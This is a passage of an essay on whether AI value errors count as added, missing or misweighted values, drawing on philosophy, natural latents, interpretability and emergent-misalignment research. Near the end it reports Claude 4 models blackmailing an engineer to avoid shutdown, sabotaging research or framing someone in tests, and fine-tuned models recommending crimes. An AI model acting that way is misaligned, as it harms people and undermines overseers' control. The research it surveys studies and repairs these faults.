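The odd lists of values have the same defence. Someone who started with the features W − F/2 and F/2 would regard real wellbeing, W, as a compound, since it is the sum of the two. But choosing different features can't make an AI's weights proportional to human weights if they weren't already, just as choosing different words can't make a false theory free of errors.

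The parallel fails for single features. Theory A is wrong in both vocabularies about whether it is hot, because the answer depends only on the weather. But the weight an AI gives a feature depends on what else is on the list. The AI that values T, the total of real and faked wellbeing, gives faked wellbeing a weight of 1 if the other feature is W, real wellbeing, and a weight of 0 if the other feature is T. This is because adding a unit of faked wellbeing raises the total when real wellbeing is held fixed, but lowers real wellbeing when the total is held fixed. So even if we proved that faked wellbeing is a perfectly good concept, we wouldn't know whether the AI gives it weight unless we could defend the whole list.

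### Joints in nature

One way to break Miller's symmetry is to say that some words, such as hot, rainy and windy, match real divisions in the world, or "carve reality at the joints", while others, such as Minnesotan, don't. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that science has to discover which properties are genuine, and that the basic terms of our best fundamental physics are our best guess at them.

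A difficulty is that we would need to know which properties are genuine before we could compare any theories. Suppose we learn only that it is rainy. If the old words are right, theory A must be closer to the truth than theory B, because the two differ only about rain. If the new words are right, B may be closer, as it is when the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that there could also be evidence about which properties are genuine, such as whether they enter into causal relations. We could then give each vocabulary a probability of being the right one, and use those probabilities to take a weighted average of each theory's distances from the truth.

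The causal test has some promise for values. Fear of complaining produces faked wellbeing, and good health contributes to real wellbeing, but hardly anything depends on W − F/2 itself. However, apparent wellbeing also has causes and effects, since governments and companies react to survey results. The test therefore rules out the trick lists but keeps both the list of W and F and the list of T and F, so the AI's error still has two possible labels.

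Armstrong's own standard is too strict for this purpose. Fundamental physics has no quantity for friendship or variety. Even if we could write human values and an AI's values as weights on physical quantities, very few of the weights would be exactly zero, so almost every error would be a misweighting. A useful standard has to allow some non-fundamental properties to be more natural than others.

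David Lewis used a standard of this kind in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) to limit which desires we may ascribe to someone. A person's behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires, some of them absurd. Someone who eats well and exercises may want a long life, or may want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. For a person born on a Tuesday, the two desires lead to the same behaviour. Lewis holds that we should ascribe the first, because more natural properties are more eligible to be what a desire is about. In his view, eligibility helps to determine what a person's desires are, so his claim is not only that strange desires are rare.

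By Lewis's rule, we shouldn't say that the AI wants W − F/2 plus three times F/2. But the rule gives little help in choosing between "it wants real and faked wellbeing" and "it wants people to seem well", because both use ordinary concepts. It also seems risky to apply to trained networks. Carlsmith's imagined AI values schmonesty, which matched honesty throughout training. Until the AI behaves differently from one that values honesty, we would have to conclude under Lewis's rule that it values honesty, because that is the more natural desire. The rule is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a system is safe, though it may be a good account of what desires are.

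### Two languages or one

Miller's argument requires the two vocabularies to describe the same possibilities, and Tichý and Graham Oddie deny that they do. The eight kinds of weather can be drawn as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ in only one condition. The true weather and the weather theory A predicts are joined by an edge in the old words but are at opposite corners in the new ones. If a possibility's place among the others is part of what makes it that possibility, at least one of Miller's translations must be wrong, so no single theory makes one error in one language and three in the other.

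This reply has consequences that are hard to accept. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics with either mass and position or mass and momentum as the basic quantities, and the argument may imply that these formulations are different theories. Two groups of forecasters with different vocabularies could also make corresponding predictions from the same evidence, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it.

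For values, the reply would mean that "the AI has an extra liking for faked wellbeing" and "the AI lacks an objection to fakery" are about different possibilities and so don't conflict. But the people who have to live with the AI are dealing with one machine, which will behave the same way under either description.

Another reply keeps both vocabularies but measures how much a person knows instead of counting the true basic sentences in a theory. Unlike that count, the amount a person knows does not change with the language, at least under some fairly simple assumptions. Someone who knows only that it is rainy has ruled out four of the eight kinds of weather. In the new words, they know that it is either both hot and Minnesotan or neither, which rules out the same four.

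Values also have quantities that stay the same when translated, such as how much humans lose when the AI gets the outcome it prefers. In the original example, the AI chose an outcome with 4 units of real wellbeing over one with 6, so humans lost 2 units whichever list we use. But this figure measures how bad an error is, not whether the AI has an extra value or a missing one.

### Using the human list

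It seems reasonable to count errors in human concepts, much as a teacher marks a translation against the original text, because the question is how far an AI's values depart from human ones. The count may not need a set of concepts that is objectively better than all others.

This standard excludes W − F/2, because nobody has valued that combination as such. It also gives the right answer for the paperclip maximizer, because it excludes the list on which the maximizer seemed only to have the wrong weights. Both features on that list mixed wellbeing with paperclips, and no sensible account of human values includes such features.

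But humans can list their own values in several ways. Some would say they want other people to have real wellbeing. Others would say they want people to seem content and also want nobody to be pretending. Both answers use human concepts and can describe the same preferences. The error of the AI that values T counts as an added value under the first answer and an omitted value under the second.

People's behaviour may suggest another list of values. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a 2024 essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, one reader notes that what people pursue tends to differ from the values they proclaim. Another argues that humans would be to a superintelligent AI what a thermostat is to us. We can say that a thermostat wants the right temperature at its sensor, in the whole room or in the whole world. We can also say that a broken thermostat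 has changed its mind, or that it would want someone to repair it. The reader concludes that working out the human ontology would be partly a matter of interpretation.

One could call an error an extra value only if it counts as extra on every list that people would accept as a fair account of what they value, and likewise for missing values. The paperclip maximizer would still have an extra value and lack the human ones. The error of the AI that wants people to seem well would not definitely count as either.

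Even if everyone agreed on a list of human values, they would have to extend it to describe an AI that cares about anything else. Suppose the list contains only W, and the AI values T, which isn't a multiple of W. If we add F to the list, the AI has an added value, and if we add T instead, it has an omitted value as well. Whatever single feature we add, the AI must give it some weight and humans give it none. Agreeing on the human list therefore establishes that this AI has an added value, which naturalness alone did not, but it doesn't settle whether the AI also has an omitted value.

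### Concepts that other minds must be able to express

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, instead ask which of one agent's concepts any other agent must be able to express if it can predict and explain the same things. If such concepts exist, we would have a reason other than convenience or human habit to prefer a list built from them.

Their model has two agents, Alice and Bob, who look at the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each uses a latent variable, which they infer rather than observe, to explain what the parts have in common. For example, suppose two guards each receive a card every morning. Both cards show the day's password, and each also has its own random number. The first card is X₁, the second is X₂, and the password is a possible latent variable.

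A natural latent has to meet two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. A guard who knows the password learns nothing more about one card from the other.
- Redundancy: each part on its own is enough to determine the latent. Either card shows the password.

Many other variables meet only one of these conditions. We can read the first letter of the password off either card, but if several passwords start with that letter, knowing it doesn't explain why the rest of the password matches. The password together with the first card's number explains the match, but the second card doesn't show that number.

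The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, that they make the same predictions about them, and that both of their latents satisfy mediation. Bob's latent can otherwise be anything. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" half follows from redundancy. We can work out Alice's latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always agree. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two answers are too. Independent answers can always agree only if they are constant once Bob's latent is known, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

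The "only if" half holds because Bob can use the whole of X₁ as his latent. This satisfies mediation, since X₂ can tell us nothing more about X₁ once we know X₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, we can estimate the temperature very precisely from any chunk large enough to measure. Once we know the temperature, knowing how the molecules move in one chunk gives us almost no information about how they move in a distant one, because their collisions are chaotic. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent. Any agent that predicts the chunks correctly and explains how they are related must have concepts from which we could calculate the temperature, even if the agent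 has no word for it.

The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Wentworth and Lorell imagine that Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. All biases of the coin are equally likely at the start. Once we know the second batch, the average uncertainty about which side won the first is 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

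Under this result, if a human concern is a natural latent over things that an AI predicts and explains well, the AI can't lack the concept in the strict sense, because its own concepts determine the latent's value. For example, if the records of two clinics both depend on real wellbeing, an AI that records only T doesn't meet the conditions, because T can't fully explain why the records agree.

### What natural latents leave open

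Two natural latents over the same parts of the world always determine each other, but they can be different lists of features. If the pair (W, F) is a natural latent, so is (T, F), because anyone who knows one pair can calculate the other. The theorem therefore doesn't settle which list to use.

We could look for parts of the world over which a single feature is a natural latent. If the two clinics' records each reveal real wellbeing and have nothing else in common, W is a natural latent over them. But two independent surveys may reveal T in the same way. We would then have good reasons to include both W and T, and perhaps F, but the three overlap, so the weights would no longer be unique.

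A natural latent may also not exist. The heights of two brothers are related because they share parents and a childhood, but neither height reveals exactly what they share. A variable that fully explains the relation will therefore fail the redundancy condition. An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value.

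Even where natural latents exist, human values may be about something else. A natural latent must be redundant, meaning the same information is available in several places. But people can care whether a friend kept a promise that left no trace, or whether a dying person was at peace, and the only evidence may be in one mind.

The theorem also doesn't limit how long the translation may be. In the comments on his essay, Wentworth describes an AI that models the whole world directly in terms of quantum fields. Its model contains humans, so in a sense it contains their concepts, but the AI never reasons with those concepts. Translating a human goal into its terms would require specifying the goal completely at the quantum level. Wentworth doesn't expect real systems to work like this, but the example shows that human concepts could be computable from an AI's model even if the AI never uses them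 to pursue its goals.

Finally, agents with the same concepts can weight them differently. For example, two people who share an office can agree on what the temperature is but disagree about whether to turn up the heating.

### Whether different networks arrive at the same concepts

Everyday experience suggests that people, at least, share many concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and Wentworth and Lorell argue that this would be impossible if babies hadn't already narrowed down the possible meanings. The main line of research on neural networks began with Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

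A network represents each input as a point in a space with many dimensions. To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues took a set of inputs, found each one's nearest neighbours in both spaces, and counted how many neighbours the two networks had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks resembled one another more. Huh and colleagues also gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, and found that the language models that were better at predicting text resembled the vision models more.

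Huh and colleagues propose that networks converge because few representations work well for many tasks, so networks that can do many things have fewer ways to differ. They also cite studies in which networks partly match brain recordings and human judgements of visual similarity. They accept that different senses may limit convergence. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

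Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the trend came from how researchers measured it. Some measures give wide networks high scores even when the two networks have nothing in common. Deep networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match among them looks better by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

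Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, which uses the similarities among all the inputs at once, correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for a measure based on shared nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that better networks increasingly agree on which things are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

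However, the nearest-neighbour measure differs from the other both in covering only small regions and in ignoring exact distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, separated these two differences. For each network, they linked all the inputs into a single tree with the smallest total length, then counted the links that two networks shared. This measure covers the whole space but still ignores exact distances. The number of shared links also generally rose with model size, and across the 204 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the number of shared neighbours.

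You et al. then gave less credit for a shared link or neighbour if the distance differed between the two networks. Under their mildest rule, a 10% difference reduced the credit to 91%, and the average scores kept about 85% of their original value. Under the next rule, the same difference reduced the credit to 39%, and the scores kept only 35% to 39%. Stricter rules are bound to lower the scores, but larger models also lost much of their advantage under them, so agreement about distances doesn't grow with model size the way agreement about neighbours does.

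These results are weaker evidence about lists of values than they seem, because two networks could agree perfectly on every distance and still use different features. For example, if a plane has W and F as its axes, turning the axes by 45 degrees keeps every distance the same but makes the new axes proportional to W + F and W − F. Human value now depends equally on both axes, while the AI that values T cares only about the first. The error that counted as an added value now counts as an omitted one. Such a rotation doesn't affect any of these measures, so they can't show that two networks have the same axes.

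Single neurons provide more direct evidence. Huh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dravid and colleagues, who found neurons that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. If many networks develop the same axes independently, that is some reason to treat those axes as the preferred ones.

Researchers also disagree about why networks converge. *Reality and Practice* accepts the observations but argues that the networks approach a statistic of which things occur together in the data, rather than reality itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise defends a shared structure of meaning but rejects the Platonic account of it. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the models alone probably can't explain the similarity, because a representation also depends on the data that researchers feed in to measure it. *The Concept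 of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that two networks can have similar internal structures without representing the same things.

Most of the networks in these studies learned from pictures that people took and text that people wrote. They may share human concepts because of that data, rather than because any good predictor would need them. The distinction matters little for systems trained on such data, but a great deal for an AI that learns mainly from other sources. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, partly supports both views, since it shares many chess concepts with humans but not all.

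### Wentworth's disagreement with Yudkowsky

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about the danger of AI to this question. Wentworth expects most human concepts to translate into a powerful AI's ontology without becoming extremely long, a view known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. His best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects it, and he gives Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

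If the hypothesis fails badly, an AI that wants to keep humans around will have its own concept of humans, and may replace people with something that fits this concept and uses fewer resources. Training an AI to follow instructions wouldn't help, because it couldn't faithfully represent what they mean. Wentworth writes that in such a world he would find a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable. *The Plan*, updated in 2025, still has natural abstraction as the main focus of his research.

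Yudkowsky's reply below the essay is less absolute than the position Wentworth ascribes to him. He would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons inside an AI, because electrons are part of the environment that both humans and AIs must predict. He expects less agreement on concepts related to actions, and least on what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". An AI that never experiences effort may lack this concept, or may instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective. He also thinks that more of the disagreement may be about whether training can reliably direct an AI towards a goal, even if the AI has the right concept. Wentworth doubts this, because he doesn't expect current training methods to do that either.

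One reader objects that an AI has to predict people, and people's behaviour depends on their values, so a good predictor would probably represent human values somewhere. The reader sees little reason, though, to expect the AI's own values to resemble them. Wentworth later said, similarly, that an AI might well need the concept "easy to understand" to predict humans, but he expected it to use the concept quite differently from how humans do.

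A reflective concept could lead to both a missing value and an extra one. Suppose developers reward an AI for explanations that people find easy to follow, and it comes to value explanations that it finds easy to process itself. Ease for humans and ease for the AI are different features, and they affect behaviour differently. If we count errors using a list that contains both features, the AI is missing the value of ease for humans and has an extra value, ease for itself.

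Another reader doubts that better prediction leads towards human concepts. The human picture of the world contains errors, and this reader expects that any system with far fewer errors will have to use very different concepts. The concepts of powerful AIs might then become more like one another's and less like ours. The concepts best suited to prediction would no longer be the ones people use to state their values.

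## Whether a trained network keeps its concerns apart

The AI's internals might single out one list of features, although neither the natural divisions of the world nor human ways of talking about values do. If its network holds a liking for faked wellbeing in one place and a liking for real wellbeing in another, the AI has two concerns regardless of which list an observer prefers. Agents that hold their concerns separately were also an exception to the proof that added and omitted values occur together, and behaviour alone could not show whether an agent is one of them.

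### A definition by intervention

Suppose engineers can remove parts of a network and insert new ones. An error is an addition if removing some part brings the AI's behaviour closer to what humans want. It is an omission if no removal would help and engineers have to insert a new part.

Suppose two AIs both value T, the total of real wellbeing W and faked wellbeing F. The first network estimates W in one part and F in another, and a later step sums them. Switching off the part for F leaves an AI that values only W, so the error is an addition. The second network has a single part that estimates the total directly from the surveys. Switching it off leaves an AI that values nothing, so engineers would instead have to insert a detector for faked answers and subtract its output. This makes the error an omission. The two AIs make the same choices in every situation, but the definition classifies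 their errors differently, and engineers can use the classification to identify which repair is available.

The definition depends on what it means to remove a part, so it needs a baseline, meaning a state that counts as the part's absence. Suppose a network values T − sF, where s is its suspicion of survey answers. Humans want s to be 1, which would leave only W, but it is 0.2. Engineers could say that the network lacks suspicion and needs another 0.8. They could also describe the same setting as credulity, c = 1 − s. The network then values W + cF with c = 0.8, and the repair is to remove all of its credulity. Setting credulity to zero fixes the network, while setting suspicion to zero makes it worse.

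Engineers can set a part's activity to zero, replace it with its average, or restore the level it had before some stage of training. The activity may never be zero in normal use, so setting it to zero can do damage simply because the state is unusual. Using the average can't reveal a constant liking, because a constant already equals its average. Restoring the earlier level helps only with errors that this stage of training caused.

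The choice of baseline can make a large difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports some of its results on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, against two baselines. Its figures imply that setting one layer's activity to zero harms the model's predictions about one and a half times as much as setting it to its average.

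The parts also have to be real units. If any pattern of activity counted as a part, engineers could write the activity of the survey-reading network as W plus F, subtract F, and call that a removal. Every omission would then count as an addition. So engineers need a reason to count a pattern as a part besides the fact that removing it would fix the problem.

### Splitting activity into features

A network's activity at one layer is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite this list as a sum of a few recurring patterns:

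activity ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b.

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. The strengths can't be negative, and training penalizes inaccurate sums and sums with many non-zero strengths. People can often tell what a direction stands for, such as text about Albert Einstein. These directions are internal features, which describe the network's activity, unlike the features in a list of values, which describe outcomes.

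Leask and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of internal features, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features each, and inserted features from larger ones into smaller ones. An inserted feature makes the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the layer more accurate if it adds something that was missing, and less accurate if it duplicates something already covered. They found that the smaller autoencoders were incomplete. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had 657 with no close match in the one with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

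The larger autoencoders had a different fault, in that a single feature could combine several simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of one with 49,152 features, and it approximated each direction with about four simpler ones. The Einstein feature broke down into science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E, among others. These breakdowns explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, but a language model shown descriptions of the simpler features picked the right original from five candidates 73% of the time.

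Their example of three colours and three shapes shows why this matters for counting errors. A small autoencoder may learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. Training rewards using fewer features at a time, so a large autoencoder may instead learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one.

Suppose a network likes blue things and squares equally, and people want it to like only squares. If the autoencoder has six features, switching off "blue" fixes the network, so it has one added value. If the autoencoder has nine features, none of them is "blue". Engineers can switch off "blue circle" and "blue triangle", but they have to halve "blue square", because people still want the network to like blue squares for being square. By this count, the network has two added values and one misweighted value. Leask and colleagues advise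 choosing the size of the autoencoder to suit the task. That is sensible for most research, but it means that whether a value counts as added or misweighted depends on the researcher's choice.

### Going back to neurons

Neurons are an obvious alternative, because they belong to the network itself. Each one computes a single number, its activation. Researchers turned to autoencoders partly because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

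Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire rejects this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Each neuron has a positive and a negative pole, one for each sign of its activation. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many jobs that seem unrelated turn out to be offshoots of one another. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing.

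In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model to zero, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random passages with 95% accuracy.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) measured what neurons do to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the model's running state. One neuron in Meta's Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so it makes the same contribution for inputs that have little in common. Shone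 and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of autoencoders. Neurons also have an advantage for the definition by intervention, because nobody has to choose how many there are and each applies a non-linear function to its own input. Rotating the neurons' axes would generally change what the network computes, even though comparisons of distances between networks could not detect a rotation, so neurons are units for a reason unrelated to repair.

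Neurons are less convincing as units of value. A neuron that represents the *Titanic* is not a liking for the *Titanic*, and none of these studies counted likings. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. If a concern is spread out in the same way, removing it means removing a group of neurons, and somebody has to decide which neurons belong to it. Larger models also have more neurons to consider. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

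A part of a network can be easy to interpret without being meaningful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that autoencoders and other methods, even causal ones, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that seemed to show responses to human emotions, because the then standard analysis did not correct for running many statistical tests at once. A claim to have found the part of a network that holds a value should therefore include a comparison, such as the effect of changing randomly chosen parts.

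Engineers can also build separate parts into a network from the start. Anthropic has studied a training method that confines a language model's knowledge with dangerous uses to modules that can be switched on or off. Removing that knowledge then means switching off its modules. However, these modules hold knowledge rather than values, and most models have no such divisions.

### A harmful persona inside the network

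Researchers have come closest to switching a value on and off in studies of emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples) to write code with security holes. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. To find out what had changed, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and ran the model on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 most promising features among those that had become more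 active and tried steering the model with each, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the network's activity as it ran.

Of the ten features that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly, the most effective was one that Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona". It responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts meant to make a chatbot play a villain. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misbehaviour. The change in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

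This looks like an addition under the definition by intervention, since removing something improves the model. But Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much their activity had increased during fine-tuning, so their search was suited to finding additions and would have missed a concern that had become inactive.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on good advice from the same field. The models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, while those trained on good advice almost never did. In the models trained on bad advice, features for villainous personas, sarcasm and manipulation had become more active, and features for refusing requests, responding to crises, using empathetic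 language and being an assistant had become less active.

Subtracting one of the features that training had strengthened in Gemma 2 reduced misaligned answers to around 1%, whichever kind of bad advice the model had been trained on. Adding weakened features back was similarly effective. In Llama, for instance, it reduced the rate of misaligned answers after training on bad medical advice from 22.9% to 1.7%.

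As a control, Vetter and colleagues also steered the healthy versions of three of the models with 50 random features each, taken from the same pool of features whose activity had changed. The most effective random feature produced at most 0.2% misaligned answers on average, compared with 2–5% for the features chosen by meaning. This rules out the possibility that steering with just any feature from the pool makes a model malicious.

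A feature that can make a normal model misbehave may not be what causes misbehaviour in a model trained on bad advice. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that were best at producing misaligned answers failed to suppress them across all three kinds of bad advice. Steering against a feature also differs from removing it, because steering subtracts the same amount everywhere, even where the feature wasn't active. This can push the network past its state before the bad training. A cleaner test would return the feature to its level before that training and change nothing else.

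The verdict also depends on the questions researchers ask the model. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, Wang and colleagues already saw a clear rise in the toxic persona feature, but the model gave no misaligned answers in their tests. Removing the feature could not have improved a perfect score, so under the definition there is no error on those questions. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad examples was higher.

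### More malice or less goodness

If subtracting malice and adding goodness both work, they may be the same operation. Suppose the network has a single axis with villainous behaviour at one end and helpful behaviour at the other. "More malice" and "less goodness" then describe the same movement along it, just as "hotter" and "less cold" describe the same change in temperature. A sparse autoencoder would still show two changes, because its feature strengths can't be negative. It needs a separate feature for each end of the axis, and one weakens as the other strengthens. Vetter and colleagues found some features strengthened and others weakened, which is compatible with a single change in the network.

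The model's behavior may also depend on two facts, the activity J of a villainous persona and the activity A of the assistant persona. Suppose the model misbehaves whenever J is larger than A. The table shows what happens if bad training changes both J and A.

| State of the model | J | A | J − A | Misbehaves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before bad training | 0 | 4 | −4 | no |
| After bad training | 3 | 2 | 1 | yes |
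| After subtracting 2 from J | 1 | 2 | −1 | no |
| After adding 2 to A | 3 | 4 | −1 | no |

Either repair is enough to stop the misbehaviour, but only undoing both changes restores the original margin of 4. Under the definition, this error counts as an addition because a removal stops the misbehaviour without an insertion. This classification depends partly on how the definition is worded. If the definition started with insertions and applied the term "addition" only when something had to be removed, the same error would be an omission.

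Researchers can compare two directions to tell whether they form one axis or two. Exactly opposite directions form one axis, so subtracting one is the same as adding the other. Otherwise, the network can be high on both at once, as it might be when an assistant voices a villain in a story and then warns the reader.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for a single direction: separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same one. The 2026 paper extracts a small set of persona directions from a model before any misaligned training, and uses random directions as a control. If the same few directions are already present before that training, that helps explain why so many kinds of bad advice have a similar effect.

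Other results suggest several directions. The ten features that Wang and colleagues found have related directions but produce different faults. The toxic persona feature makes the model recommend crimes without making it less accurate, while a feature for satire makes it state falsehoods. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice also misbehave in different ways, and no model's misbehavior matches the effect of any single feature.

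An experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also suggests that honesty and good conduct are partly separate in a trained network. Fine-tuning a Llama model on risky financial advice raised its misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering it towards honesty, using a direction taken from the original model, raised the honesty score to 74.6–79.4%, depending on the method, but reduced misaligned answers only to 20.8–24.2%. If honesty and good conduct lay on a single axis, a model that had become more honest than the original should have stopped misbehaving. The loss of honesty can therefore explain at most part of the misalignment, though strong steering may have side effects of its own.

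Malice and goodness in these models seem to be several directions that training tends to move together. If so, "more malice" and "less goodness" are partly separate changes, and emergent misalignment involves both. Neither is purely an added or omitted value, because the villainous persona was in the network before the bad training and the assistant persona is still there afterwards. Training changed how much each persona counts, which is a misweighting.

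*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a different explanation, in which the model loses some of its ability to keep personas apart. The model would then be missing a distinction, like the maze agent that may barely have distinguished diamonds from circles. To separate the two explanations, the paper proposes repeating the harmful fine-tuning while also training the model to keep answering questionnaires differently for each persona. If the assistant still drifted towards villainy, that would show that a shift between personas can happen without any collapse.

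### Repair by training

Companies usually correct a model's values by training it further rather than by steering. Wang and colleagues found that this can be surprisingly easy with a model that gave misaligned answers after being trained on insecure code. Training it further on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on data from another field mainly suppresses the spread of the misbehaviour, whereas training on data from the same field does more to reverse the original change.

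Engineers repaired the model by training it on good examples, but this doesn't show that the network was missing a value. Training adjusts the whole network, and good examples can weaken one part of it as well as strengthen another. Subtracting a persona had also worked on the same kind of error.

The same difficulty arises with a more realistic failure. In tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such acts, the habit might have spread from training in other skills, or the safety training might have had gaps. The safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, whereas in the tests the model had tools and could act on its own.

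They concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. In situations that this training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, which probably included plenty of science fiction about dangerous AIs. This explanation involves both an omission from the safety training and something present in the network, a script for how an AI behaves in a dramatic story.

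Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged the results of three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
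| The same, with more cases | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the training examples that resembled the tests, the model always behaved well. Examples that only showed good conduct helped little, while those that also explained why the conduct was right helped a great deal. The advice examples matched the largest set of test-like examples with about a twenty-eighth of the data, even though the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. But the advice had to be good. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, and without this step the rate was 19%.

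The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit than models trained on cases resembling the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such cases and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models not trained on such cases.

In other experiments, training models on both documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

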